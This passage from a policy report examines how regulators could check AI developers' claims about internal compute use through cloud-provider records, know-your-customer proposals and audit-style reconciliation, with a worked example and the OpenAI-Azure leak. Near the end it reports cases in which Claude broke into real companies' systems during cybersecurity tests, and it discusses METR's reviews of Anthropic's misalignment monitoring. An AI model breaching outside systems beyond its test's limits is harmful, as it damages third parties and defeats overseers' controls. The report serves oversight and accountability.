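Norway applies the GDPR but is not an EU member, and the e-Evidence Regulation does not bind it. The Data Act applies there only if Norway and its partners in the European Economic Area have adopted it, which an investigator would need to check.

American prosecutors could still use the CLOUD Act to get the Norwegian records from the cloud provider's headquarters. The French judge could still send an order to the provider's EU office, if the provider offered the service in the EU. Neither would need a Norwegian court as long as the provider controlled the records.

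That would change if a Norwegian landlord owned the building and metered its electricity. The landlord might have a reading for every minute and the cloud provider only a monthly bill, so an order to the provider would produce only the bill. To get the detailed readings, the American prosecutors or the French judge would normally have to ask Norway for legal assistance or persuade the landlord to cooperate.

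## Requiring cloud providers to keep and report records

A checker who demands records after a developer has made its statement gets only what the provider happened to keep, and some records may already have been deleted or lost detail. A law that specified in advance what providers must record and how long they must keep it would prevent most of these problems.

If every provider used the same fields, a checker could add up a developer's hours at Amazon, Google and SpaceX without first working out what each company meant by an hour of use. With a fixed retention period, checkers wouldn't have to rush to send preservation requests. Providers would also create the records before anyone disputed a statement, when neither they nor the developer could know which details would matter.

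Most proposals to make cloud providers keep and report records borrow from banking, where know-your-customer rules require banks to verify who their clients are, keep records on them and report suspicious activity.

### Proposals from researchers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) addresses a gap in US export controls. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips through the cloud, and American providers did not have to check who was renting them. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned such rentals. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because rented computing power is easier to control than exported chips. A provider can see how much each customer uses and can cut off access at any time, whereas nobody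 can recall a chip once it has left the country.

They proposed that the government set a threshold in total operations, high enough to leave out customers who are not training frontier models. Providers already bill by the chip-hour and could convert those hours into operations. The government would revise the threshold as training became more efficient. Providers would also have to cooperate with each other, since a customer could otherwise stay below the threshold by splitting its work among several of them.

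Above the threshold, a provider would have to collect identifying information, look for fraud, keep records and report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The government could also order the provider to refuse some customers. Egan and Heim wanted the Commerce Department to run the scheme and the United States to persuade other countries to adopt compatible rules.

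They thought the scheme could also help the government verify that leading AI companies were keeping their voluntary commitments. But they limited the proposal to model development, so it didn't cover large-scale inference, which makes up most internal use. If a developer finished training a model in January and its staff ran it for the rest of the year, the scheme might produce no report about that use.

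Heim and colleagues gave providers a larger part in 2024. They described four roles:

- As a **securer**, the provider protects models and data from theft and protects important AI services from attack.
- As a **record keeper**, it collects and maintains high-level information about how much computing power each customer uses.
- As a **verifier**, it checks customers' identities and some of their activities, such as whether a customer has reported a training run that the law requires it to report.
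- As an **enforcer**, it limits or refuses computing power to customers who break the rules.

Airlines already do something similar when they keep passenger lists, check identities and deny boarding. For checking a statement about internal use, the role of record keeper is the most useful and the least intrusive. The role of enforcer is much riskier because the same machines may serve a developer's staff and its customers. A provider that cut off access over a disputed report could take down a service that millions of people use. A regulator should decide whether to cut off access, after hearing from the developer.

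Heim and colleagues would extend record keeping to American customers that use frontier-scale computing power. They also argue that an AI company should not escape the rules by classing its computing power as "internal", which here refers to who supplies the machines, not who uses the model. They want the rules to cover companies such as Meta that run their own data centres.

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

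The US Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers. It covers virtual machines, managed services and bare metal. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to obtain:

- its name, including any other names it does business under
- its address, the country where it is organised and the places where it will use the service
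- its means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the network addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access

The provider would also have to identify each beneficial owner, meaning a person who controls the customer or owns at least 25% of it. It would verify these details through documents or other means, and would need a procedure for refusing, restricting or closing accounts it could not verify. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used, so the list of access times could long outlast the standard activity logs at AWS and Azure. But the required records do not include the number of accelerators or the hours of use.

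A separate part of the proposal would require providers to tell the government about large training runs by foreign customers. The department planned to publish the technical conditions that determine which models are covered, and it was mainly concerned with models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal defines training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which would cover reinforcement learning but not employees' use of a finished model.

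American developers would mostly be exempt. Once a provider had verified that a customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the rest of the rule would not apply to the account. A company organised under American law is a US person, and so are its foreign branches, but a subsidiary organised under Irish law is not. If an American developer rented machines through an Irish subsidiary, the provider might have to keep more records on the subsidiary's account than on the developer's main one.

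The rule is still only a proposal, according to AGORA, the public database that reproduces its text, so it does not bind any provider. It was based on two executive orders. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the later one, Executive Order 14110, which called for providers to report foreign customers' training runs. He left in place Executive Order 13984, which he had signed in January 2021 and which calls for the identity checks. The Commerce Department could therefore finalise the identity checks under the older order, but it would need another legal basis for the training reports.

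The older order in turn depends on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, declared in 2015. That emergency was still active in June 2025, when an order published in the Federal Register (2025) amended the original declaration. It lapses unless the president renews it each year. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) shows which emergencies remain in effect and is a good place to check before relying on the older order.

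### Microsoft's proposal of December 2026

Microsoft has supported know-your-customer duties for years. Its president, Smith, told a Senate subcommittee that AI developers should have to know "their customer, their cloud, and their content" (Smith, 2023). On 8 December 2026 he asked Congress to pass a broader AI safety law in the first half of 2027.

The details are in Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), a white paper published the same day. Its executive summary asks providers to establish three things:

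- who is obtaining frontier-scale computing power, or special access to high-risk AI capabilities
- who ultimately controls that access
- whether later activity "indicates compromise, evasion, or serious misuse"

The summary also calls for a common international baseline for verifying customers and their owners, monitoring them, keeping records and sharing information. It does not give a numerical threshold for "frontier-scale" or list the fields a provider would record.

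KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* describes the checks as modelled on anti-money-laundering rules. They would cover intermediaries as well as direct customers and continue after the provider had granted access, which would help with resold capacity. According to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026), providers would also have to report potentially questionable behaviour, and the wider aim is to curb harmful AI development by US rivals such as China.

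*Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) lists these customer checks under preventing misuse. A different part of Microsoft's plan addresses developers' use of their own models. According to *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026), Smith wants to bar private companies from autonomous recursive self-improvement with unlimited computing power. He also asked lawmakers to consider limiting how much computing power companies can use at the absolute frontier.

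Provider records could help enforce a limit on total computing power. They would help much less with a ban on recursive self-improvement, because whether work fell under the ban would depend on how far humans oversaw it. The white paper separately proposes that controls outside each AI agent monitor what it does and "preserve independently verifiable records". If a developer applied this to the agents it uses internally, those records would reveal far more about internal use than a customer check would.

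The proposal faces political obstacles. KBY Technologies reports that the Trump administration opposes AI regulation and that a bipartisan bill would probably face a veto. Broadband Breakfast's *Microsoft President Joins Industry Calls for AI Safety Guardrails* (2026) mentions that Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is preparing an AI safety bill with a "kill switch". Any bill not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

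### Why customer checks reveal little about internal use

If a know-your-customer law had been in force in May 2026, when Anthropic rented the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX, SpaceX would have verified Anthropic's identity, which was not in doubt, and recorded who controlled the company and how it paid. SpaceX might also have reported a large training run if the law covered American customers. But its report would have been the same whether Anthropic used the machines to serve customers or to run an unreleased model for its own staff.

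| Proposal | Customers covered | What the provider would record or report | Would it show internal inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | Those above a threshold in total operations | Identity, computing power used, high-risk customers | No; inference is outside its scope |
| Heim and colleagues, 2024 | Frontier-scale users, including American ones and companies with their own data centres | Identity, computing power used, broad type of work | Only as part of all inference |
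| US Department of Commerce, 2024 | Foreign customers | Identity, owners, payment, access times, large training runs | No |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Those obtaining frontier-scale computing power or high-risk capabilities | Identity, who controls the access, signs of misuse | Not unless it looked like misuse |

A scheme that covered American developers would still solve the checker's problem of finding all of a developer's providers. If each provider had to report every frontier-scale customer to the same agency, the agency could list a developer's providers in a day. Checks on intermediaries would also reveal when one provider was supplying a developer through another.

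### Designing a rule for internal use

A rule aimed at internal use should set its threshold by the computing power a company has available, not by the size of its training runs, because a developer can use a model heavily for months after training ends. One possible threshold is an average of 10,000 H100 equivalents over a quarter. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take about nine and a half months to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> operations in ARI's proposal, so the rule would cover a company well before it had done that much computing.

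The threshold has to apply to the combined use of a developer and its affiliates across all providers. Otherwise a developer could rent 6,000 accelerators from each of two providers, and neither would report it. No provider can see the total, so developers should have to register once they cross the threshold and name every provider they use. The regulator could then tell those providers to start keeping the required records. To catch developers that did not register, each provider could also report any customer with more than, say, 1,000 accelerators.

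The records should separate what the provider measures from what the developer declares:

| Field | Who supplies it | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, affiliates and any reseller | Provider | Updated with each change |
| Site, chip model and machine IDs | Provider | Each assignment and release |
| Accelerator-hours assigned, and hours out of service | Provider | Hourly |
| Power, and chip load where the provider can measure it | Provider | Hourly for each machine |
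| Power for the whole site | Provider or building operator | At least two readings a second |
| Traffic leaving each group of machines | Provider | Hourly totals, without contents |
| Type of work | Developer | Hours of pretraining, post-training, internal inference, customer inference and idle time |
| Machines set aside for internal use | Developer | Before the work starts |

The last field would make the others more useful. If a developer had to declare in advance that 5,000 accelerators were for internal use, the provider's records would show how much computing those accelerators did. An inspector would still have to check that staff used no other accelerators.

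The rule would need to specify what happens when a developer reassigns machines during the day. It should also specify which category covers the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning.

Three years would be a reasonable retention period, because it would cover a dispute that began a year after the event and took another two years to reach the exchange of evidence. Providers need to keep the site's power readings at full detail, since averages would hide the regular power swings of a training run. This takes little storage, as two readings a second from one meter come to about 63 million a year, which fit in half a gigabyte.

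The provider should send quarterly totals to the agency that receives the developer's own reports on internal use, since separate agencies might never compare the two. The provider could keep the detailed records and send the agency a hash of each day's file. The agency would then hold much less of the sensitive data but still have good protection against anyone rewriting the records after a dispute began.

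The law would have to authorise these reports expressly, because the Stored Communications Act restricts what a covered provider may give a civil regulator. An agency that tried to require them by regulation alone could expect a legal challenge. The law should also exempt the records from public records requests, restrict which officials can open them, and forbid their use for unrelated purposes such as tax or immigration enforcement. The developer should be able to see and correct the records about itself, and the provider should keep the original entry beside each correction.

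The provider should be liable for its meter readings and machine counts, but not for a developer's false description of its work. The developer should be liable for that description and for leaving out any provider it uses. Fines have to be large relative to the computing power at stake, because a developer that concealed 10,000 H100s, which cost about $44 million a quarter to rent, might treat a fixed fine of $1 million as a minor expense.

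Finally, the rule must cover data centres that developers run for themselves, or Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would report very little. Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies might keep the same kind of records on their own computing power. Because those records would not be independent, the regulator would need to compare them with other evidence, such as the electricity company's readings, chip suppliers' delivery figures, or a count of the machines during an unannounced visit. Daily hashes would be especially useful at these sites, because they would at least force the company to commit to its figures before it knew which ones the regulator would examine.

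### Objections

Customers might trust cloud providers less if those providers compiled records for the government. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, especially to public bodies. A high threshold addresses much of this objection, since a hospital or ministry renting 200 accelerators would fall far below it. Only a few very large companies would exceed it, and the provider already has most of the data for billing and maintenance.

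The objection is stronger against checks for misuse, like those Microsoft proposes. To decide whether a customer's activity is suspicious, a provider may have to look more closely at what the customer is doing, and that closer look also raises harder constitutional questions. A provider can comply with a rule to record hours, power and traffic without deciding whether the activity is suspicious.

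Cost is unlikely to be a serious obstacle for companies of this size. Hourly readings from 100,000 accelerators over three years would make about 2.6 billion rows. At ten numbers per row, that is roughly 210 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Staff, software and audits would cost much more than storage, but even a $10 million compliance programme would add only about 0.6% to the $1.75 billion or so a year that it costs to rent 100,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each.

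Trade secrets are a more serious concern. A leak could help competitors, and an agency holding detailed records on every frontier developer would be an attractive target for foreign spies. Keeping the detailed files with the providers reduces this risk, because they already hold similar data and an intruder would have to break into each one. The quarterly totals would be less sensitive, since Epoch AI already publishes similar estimates. The declared split between internal and customer use would be new information, and the regulator should protect it most carefully.

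Critics also suspect that large companies want rules that smaller ones cannot afford to follow. In *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, Endicott (2026) compares Microsoft's campaign to pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals. Microsoft would benefit if customer checks became a reason to choose an established cloud, and a specialist like TensorWave must spread compliance costs over fewer customers. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited because their measures apply only to providers that can support very large AI projects. That limit exempts small general-purpose clouds, but not a specialist that supplies a frontier developer.

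Microsoft says larger providers should share their tools with smaller ones, according to KBY Technologies. This could lower costs, but a small provider would be unwise to run its customer checks on a rival's system if the rival could see the results. The government could avoid this problem by publishing a free file format and software that each provider runs itself. The US Department of Commerce's proposal would also save money by letting a company that only resells another provider's machines adopt that provider's identification programme instead of writing its own.

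A developer could also avoid the rule by moving its internal work to machines the rule does not cover. If the rule covered only rented machines, developers would have one more reason to own their data centres, and Anthropic and OpenAI are already leasing sites more directly. Applying the same duties to every site would remove that incentive, though the regulator would still have weaker evidence from sites where the developer kept its own records.

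Moving abroad would not be easy, because a large cluster needs a building, chips and a great deal of electricity. American law could also still cover many foreign sites. The Commerce Department's definition covers any infrastructure service that an American company owns, wherever the machines are, so it would include an Amazon data centre in Ireland. For sites owned by foreign companies, Congress could require developers to rent only from providers that agreed to keep the same records. The proposed rule would similarly require American suppliers to make sure that their foreign resellers identified their customers.

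None of this would apply to a foreign developer using foreign-owned machines in its own country. Heim and colleagues therefore consider it essential that several countries adopt such requirements. Otherwise, AI work could move to wherever oversight is weakest.

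## Comparing the records with the developer's account

The cloud provider's records and the developer's account of the same machines will almost never agree exactly. The checker therefore has to distinguish the small differences that any two sets of records would show from a difference that only a false statement can explain.

### Preparing the two accounts

The checker should work in this order:

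1. Fix the exact start and end of the period.
2. Convert every chip to a common unit.
3. Match each machine in the providers' records to a site and cluster in the developer's account.
4. Set a tolerance, meaning the largest difference that known errors could explain.
5. Compare the totals, then the shares.
6. Ask both sides about any difference larger than the tolerance.

The period needs a time zone as well as dates. If a developer's quarter ends at midnight in California and a provider's log uses Coordinated Universal Time, the two periods end seven or eight hours apart. For 400,000 accelerators, an eight-hour gap is 3.2 million accelerator-hours.

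The cloud provider's records and the developer's account could both be converted to H100 equivalents, a unit Epoch AI uses. The checker and the developer should agree on the conversion ratios first and apply the same ones to both.

Matching the provider's records to the developer's takes the most work, because the developer may know a cluster by a project name while the provider identifies it by account number and building. The checker should list each machine once, with the provider's serial number beside the developer's name for the cluster. If a provider assigned machines that the developer did not mention, the developer may have hidden a cluster or forgotten an affiliate's account. If the developer lists machines that no provider recognises, the checker has probably missed a provider. Because a share of the wrong total is meaningless, the totals have to agree before anyone compares shares.

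The checker should base the tolerance on measured errors where possible. For example, the checker could test the job classification method on jobs whose type nobody disputes and see how often it is wrong. The checker should write the tolerance down and give the developer a copy before opening the records, because someone who has already seen a gap of 3% can easily find reasons for a tolerance of 2% or 4%.

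### Asking the provider directly

Financial auditors call their version of this step confirmation. The auditor writes to someone outside the company, such as its bank, and asks about the company's accounts. For audits of US public companies, the PCAOB's *AS 2310* requires the auditor to choose what to ask about, and to send the request and receive the answer directly. The international standard, ISA 505, also requires the auditor to keep control of the requests. The company never handles the request or the reply, so it can't change them.

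Under the American standard, if a bank sends its answer to the company instead of the auditor, the auditor has to ask for it again and treat the bank as not having answered until the new copy arrives. An answer given only by telephone does not count either. A checker could apply both rules to cloud providers. A call with an Amazon engineer is a good way to find out what to request, but Amazon should send the figures to the checker directly and in writing.

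The wording of the request can also affect how reliable the answer is. If a checker writes, "Our figure for this customer is 324 million accelerator-hours. Do you agree?", a busy employee might agree without looking. The checker could instead send a blank form for the provider to fill in the number. The PCAOB notes that blank forms may give more reliable evidence but may get fewer answers, because they take more effort. A checker who needs answers from only five or six providers can follow up with each one.

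With another kind of request, the outside party replies only if it disagrees with the figure. Silence could then mean that the figure is right or that nobody read the letter, so auditors may not rely on these requests alone.

The auditor must also consider whether the outside party has a reason to mislead. Similarly, a checker must consider the provider's financial ties to the developer. Other warning signs include a reply that comes from a different address, lacks a signature, or omits the original request.

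If the auditor gets no reliable answer, they have to find the evidence another way. For cash, they can, for example, view the account directly on the bank's secure website. A checker could similarly watch the provider's staff run the search, or get read-only access to the provider's metering system. A shared folder that the developer manages would be a poor substitute. The PCAOB forbids auditors to exchange confirmations through an intermediary if the company can override the intermediary's controls.

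Auditors also consider asking about more than the balance, such as other loans and unwritten side agreements. A checker should likewise ask each provider whether it supplies the developer under any other arrangement, including free credits, trial capacity and machines in an affiliate's name.

Auditors have often failed to follow these simple rules. A PCAOB notice in the Federal Register (2023) mentions continuing problems that inspectors found with confirmations, and enforcement cases against auditors who failed to keep control of the process.

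The comparison with banking is limited because a cloud provider can confirm how many computing hours it assigned to a developer, but not how the developer divided them between customers and staff. A bank, by contrast, knows the balance of an account, which is what the auditor wants to confirm.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer states that from 1 January to 31 March it used at least 70% of its accelerator-hours, busy or idle, for external inference. The AI Futures Project suggested 70% as the floor. The developer rents from two clouds and has its own data centre. Each of its newer chips does 2.5 times as much work as an H100.

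| Where the machines are | Actual chips | H100 equivalents | Accelerator-hours in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | 150,000 H100s | 150,000 | 324.0 million |
| Cloud B | 68,000 newer chips | 170,000 | 367.2 million |
| The developer's own site | 32,000 newer chips | 80,000 | 172.8 million |
| Total | 250,000 | 400,000 | 864.0 million |

The cloud providers hold 320,000 of the 400,000 equivalent chips, which account for 691.2 million of the 864 million chip-hours. For the developer's claim to be true, at least 604.8 million chip-hours must have gone to external inference.

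Before the quarter began, the developer declared which machines would serve customers, so the checker can sort the hours in the cloud providers' records by use. The checker has tested the sorting and allows for a 5% error in the hours of customer service. Nobody outside the developer has records from its own site.

The checker can still calculate the lowest and highest shares that fit the clouds' records. At one extreme, the developer's own site did no external inference. At the other, it did nothing else:

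Lowest share = C ÷ T

Highest share = (C + U) ÷ T

C is the hours of customer service at the clouds, U is the hours at the site without outside records, and T is the total. The table shows the result for two possible values of C. The last calculation raises C by 5% to allow for the error.

| Customer service at the clouds | Lowest share | Highest share | Highest share with 5% error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
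| 430 million hours | 49.8% | 69.8% | 72.3% | The records do not contradict the claim |
| 380 million hours | 44.0% | 64.0% | 66.2% | The claim fails |

With a tolerance of 5%, the records do not contradict the developer's claim. At 430 million hours, the highest possible share is just under 70%, which seems to make the claim false. But the developer is only 2 million hours short of the floor, and an error of about 0.5% in the sorting would be enough to make up the difference. The checker has to set the tolerance before making the comparison, because a tolerance of zero would have produced the opposite verdict.

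With 380 million hours, the claim fails even if the developer's own site served customers around the clock and the sorting missed 5% of customer service. The sorting would have to miss almost 14% for the claim to hold.

The checker should also repeat the calculation with other reasonable conversion ratios. Suppose 220 million of the 380 million hours were at Cloud A and the rest at Cloud B. If each newer chip counted as two H100s instead of 2.5, the highest share before allowing for error would rise from 64.0% to 64.3%. The ratio makes little difference here, though it could matter more if nearly all the customer service were on one kind of chip.

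#### Why partial records can refute the claim but not confirm it

The checker can refute the claim by assuming that every hour without outside records went to serving customers and showing that the total is still too low. Confirming the claim requires assuming that none of those hours did. The cloud records alone would then have to show 604.8 million hours spent serving customers, or 87.5% of everything the clouds supplied. Allowing for the 5% error raises this to about 637 million hours, or 92%. A truthful developer could easily fall short of that, for instance by training its models at the clouds and serving customers from its own site.

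Even 92% would not fully confirm the developer's claim, because staff might have used machines that the developer had declared for customers. The clouds' readings would probably not reveal this, since internal and external inference look so alike. Removing the staff's hours from C would lower both ends of the range, which could make a passing claim fail but could not make a failing claim pass.

If the developer had not declared which machines served customers, the checker could count only total inference. The 380 million hours would then be the most the clouds could have supplied for serving customers, and the true figure might be much lower. The upper limit of 66.2% would still refute the claim, but the lower limit would be useless, since all the inference could have been internal.

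Records from the developer's own site would narrow the range. If its logs showed 120 million hours of external inference there and the cloud providers' records showed 430 million, the share would be 63.7%. The developer controls those logs but has no reason to weaken its own claim, so a low figure from them would be fairly convincing.

### Finding out why the accounts differ

A mismatch between the developer's statement and the records does not show that anyone lied. Auditors have the same problem when a bank's answer differs from the company's books, and the PCAOB expects them to resolve the difference, generally by examining information from outside the company. The developer should have a chance to explain a mismatch, but the checker should then look for evidence of the explanation in someone else's records.

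| Possible innocent cause | What happened | Question that separates it from a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Idle reservations | The developer paid for machines it did not use | Does the provider's telemetry show that those machines were idle at those times? |
| Timing | One account dates a machine from delivery and the other from its first job | Does the difference disappear if both accounts use the delivery records? |
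| Resale | A second cloud supplied the machines, or both clouds counted them | Do the same serial numbers appear in another provider's records? |
| Different definitions | The developer counted text generated for reinforcement learning as inference, and the checker counted it as training | Did the developer use this definition in writing before anyone questioned the figure? |
| Repairs | The provider assigned machines that did not work | Do the fault reports cover the same machines and dates? |
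| Managed services | The developer included customers' use of its model on a cloud's own service | Does the difference match the use that the cloud metered? |

An explanation also has to account for enough hours to close the gap. In the example with 380 million hours, the clouds' figure comes to 399 million after the allowance for error, but the claim requires 432 million. The missing 33 million hours equal about 15,000 equivalent chips running for the whole quarter. A week of repairs on 5,000 chips would explain 0.84 million hours, less than 3% of the gap.

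A difference in definition can explain the discrepancy by itself. Suppose that 10% of all the hours were idle, that all the idle machines were at the clouds, and that the developer's 70% referred only to computing power in use. The total would fall from 864 million hours to 777.6 million, and the highest possible share would rise from 64.0% to 71.1%, so the claim would no longer fail. If the idle machines had instead been at the developer's own site, they could not have served customers, and the highest possible share would be only 60.0%. Whether the definition explains the discrepancy therefore depends on where the idle machines were, and telemetry can show whether machines at the clouds were idle.

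A developer that changes its definition after seeing the result deserves less trust than one that published the definition in advance. The checker could also apply the new definition to earlier quarters. If the developer's claims for those quarters fail under the new definition, the developer probably did not use it at the time.

When the evidence does not settle the matter, the checker should report the range and the unresolved explanation instead of choosing whichever verdict seems more likely. For example, the checker could report that the records allow a share of up to 66%, and that the developer attributes the difference to idle machines for which no telemetry survives. That finding is useful, and a regulator would learn from it exactly which records providers should keep next time.

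### The leaked figures on OpenAI's spending with Microsoft

Nobody has published a full comparison of this kind. The closest public case came from a leak and concerns money instead of accelerator-hours. In November 2025, Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* reported OpenAI's spending on inference at Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and its payments under an agreement to share 20% of its revenue with Microsoft. Both sets of figures differed greatly from earlier press reports about OpenAI's finances.

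| | Leaked figure | Earlier press report |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, 2024 | $3.77 billion | $2 billion |
| Inference, first half of 2025 | $5.02 billion | $2.5 billion, reported as "cost of revenue" |
| Revenue, 2024 | At least $2.47 billion | $3.7 billion, a forecast |
| Revenue, first half of 2025 | At least $2.27 billion | $4.3 billion |

In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI spent another $3.65 billion on inference at Azure, which brought the total since the start of 2024 to about $12.4 billion. Zitron calculated the revenue figures himself by dividing each payment to Microsoft by 20%, so the $454.7 million paid in the first half of 2025 implied at least $2.27 billion of revenue.

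The leak is weaker evidence than records that a provider sends directly to a checker. Zitron viewed what a press report carried by Briefly's *OpenAI has spent $12B on inference with Microsoft* describes as internal Microsoft financial documents. Readers could not examine them to see what each line covered or whether pages were missing. Zitron discussed the data with a Financial Times reporter before publishing, and both companies declined to comment to the newspaper. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* points out that nobody has officially confirmed the figures.

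Zitron later clarified that the figures use accrual accounting, which records a cost in the quarter when OpenAI used the service, regardless of when it paid. Late payment therefore does not explain the gap.

Different definitions might explain part of the gap in inference costs. Companies normally use "cost of revenue" for the cost of what they sold, but Zitron believed the reported figure meant inference. If OpenAI recorded inference for free users or its own staff under another heading, Microsoft could have billed $5.02 billion for inference while OpenAI's cost of revenue was $2.5 billion. Some of the difference could then be internal use. To find out how much, a checker would need OpenAI's ledgers and its records of who made each request.

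A better explanation for the revenue gap is that money passed in both directions. Microsoft also paid OpenAI a share of its revenue from its search engine, Bing, and from selling OpenAI's models through Azure. ForkLog, citing TechCrunch, reports that the leaked payments were net, meaning that Microsoft had already subtracted what it owed OpenAI. Dividing a net payment by 20% underestimates OpenAI's revenue.

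If OpenAI's revenue in the first half of 2025 was $4.3 billion, Microsoft's 20% share came to $860 million. The leaked payment was $454.7 million, so Microsoft would have had to subtract about $405 million. At the same 20% rate, that means about $2 billion of Microsoft's own sales in six months. This figure can't be checked against Microsoft's accounts because, according to Villpress' *OpenAI Leaked Documents Reveal the Scale of Its Payments to Microsoft*, the company does not separately report its revenue from Bing or from the Azure service for OpenAI's models.

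The leak also covers only part of OpenAI's computing. It has no figure for training, which OpenAI mostly paid for with credits from Microsoft, according to Villpress. A checker who looked only at cash payments would have missed most of the training. The leak also leaves out CoreWeave and Google. Holmes and Efrati reported in *Why Microsoft Let OpenAI Play the Field* that Microsoft had received nearly all of OpenAI's spending on servers over the previous three years, but that OpenAI had recently signed very large deals with Microsoft's rivals. So Azure's figures are a fairly good guide to OpenAI's total computing in 2024, but a worse one for later periods.

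The leak gives no hourly price either, so the number of accelerator-hours is uncertain. At $2 an hour per H100, the $3.65 billion that OpenAI spent on inference in the third quarter of 2025 would pay for about 826,000 H100s running for the whole quarter.

If the leaked documents were genuine and complete for Azure, any estimate of $2 billion for OpenAI's total inference costs in 2024 was too low, because costs from other providers could only add to the leaked total. The revenue figures are less conclusive, because the subtraction could account for the whole gap.

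A checker should read the current contract before repeating the revenue calculation for later years. Muppidi and Holmes reported in *OpenAI to Save $97 Billion Through 2030 in Latest Microsoft Deal* that OpenAI and Microsoft had since changed the terms. Under the old terms, OpenAI might have paid Microsoft as much as $135 billion through 2030.

### What securities filings add

Publicly traded cloud companies must publish audited accounts. US accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. CoreWeave's March 2025 prospectus named Microsoft as the source of 62% of its 2024 revenue, but the company's 2025 figures don't name its largest customer. Amazon's and Google's revenues are so large that even Anthropic's payments can't be identified in their accounts.

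A filing from the developer can be more useful. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's prospectus is now on file with the US securities regulator. The prospectus gives Anthropic's minimum commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A checker can compare these with what the cloud companies report and look for any obligation that only one side reports.

The provider's records and the developer's account may cover different periods. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so Oracle's quarters don't match calendar quarters. If a developer's statement covers January to March, Oracle's published accounts combine March with April and May.

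Filings can contradict a developer's statements about who its suppliers are or how much it has agreed to pay, but they contain almost nothing about what the machines did.

### Evidence from inside the developer

People with access to the developer can answer many questions that cloud providers cannot, such as which model staff used and why. But they depend much more on the developer's cooperation, and may not know about machines that the developer has left out of its logs.

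| Source | What it can show that a provider cannot | How a provider's records could help |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators working inside the company | Which models staff used, for what, and how the company monitored them | By listing the machines that should appear in the company's logs |
| Reviewers of an unpublished report | The evidence behind the company's conclusions, including examples it kept from the public | By supplying a total that the company did not write |
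| Whistleblowers | Orders to hide or relabel work, and the reasons for them | By testing the date and size of a job that the whistleblower describes |

#### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risks from the company's models, including those that only its staff used. An appendix in the public version describes how Anthropic monitors internal use, through automated checks after the fact, restricted environments for AI agents and software that blocks some actions. Most of this monitoring would look like additional inference to a cloud provider.

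METR reviewed a fuller internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. They thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

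Neither the public report alone nor every record Amazon and Google hold would have been enough to reach that last finding. However, the review relied entirely on what Anthropic had written in the internal report, so the reviewers could test whether the report's evidence supported its conclusions but not whether Anthropic had left out a cluster. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, though it removed nothing.

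METR had seen more when it wrote its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It received internal material and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed staff.

#### Evaluators who work inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR much closer access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and space in its offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive details.

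These evaluators could help where cloud records are weakest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing and training as an example of what the company is willing to show evaluators but considers too commercially sensitive to publish. If evaluators can read the software that assigns jobs to machines, they could check whether work labelled as customer service came from customers. A checker could then compare the evaluators' total with the providers'.

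The arrangement has produced findings that no cloud provider could make. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Readers cannot check most of the reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the removals mattered and describe in general terms what it had to leave out. It also acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have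 to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

Evaluators can also miss what the company has missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where a model might have reached the internet, and found three where Claude had broken into real companies' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed another set of transcripts, which staff found only while gathering material for METR. That set contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

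In all four cases, the machines were supposed to have no internet access, but someone had misconfigured them. A provider's network records could show this without anyone reading a transcript, if the tests ran on machines whose traffic the provider measured. A list of every machine that sent data to the internet would also have let Anthropic check whether its search was complete.

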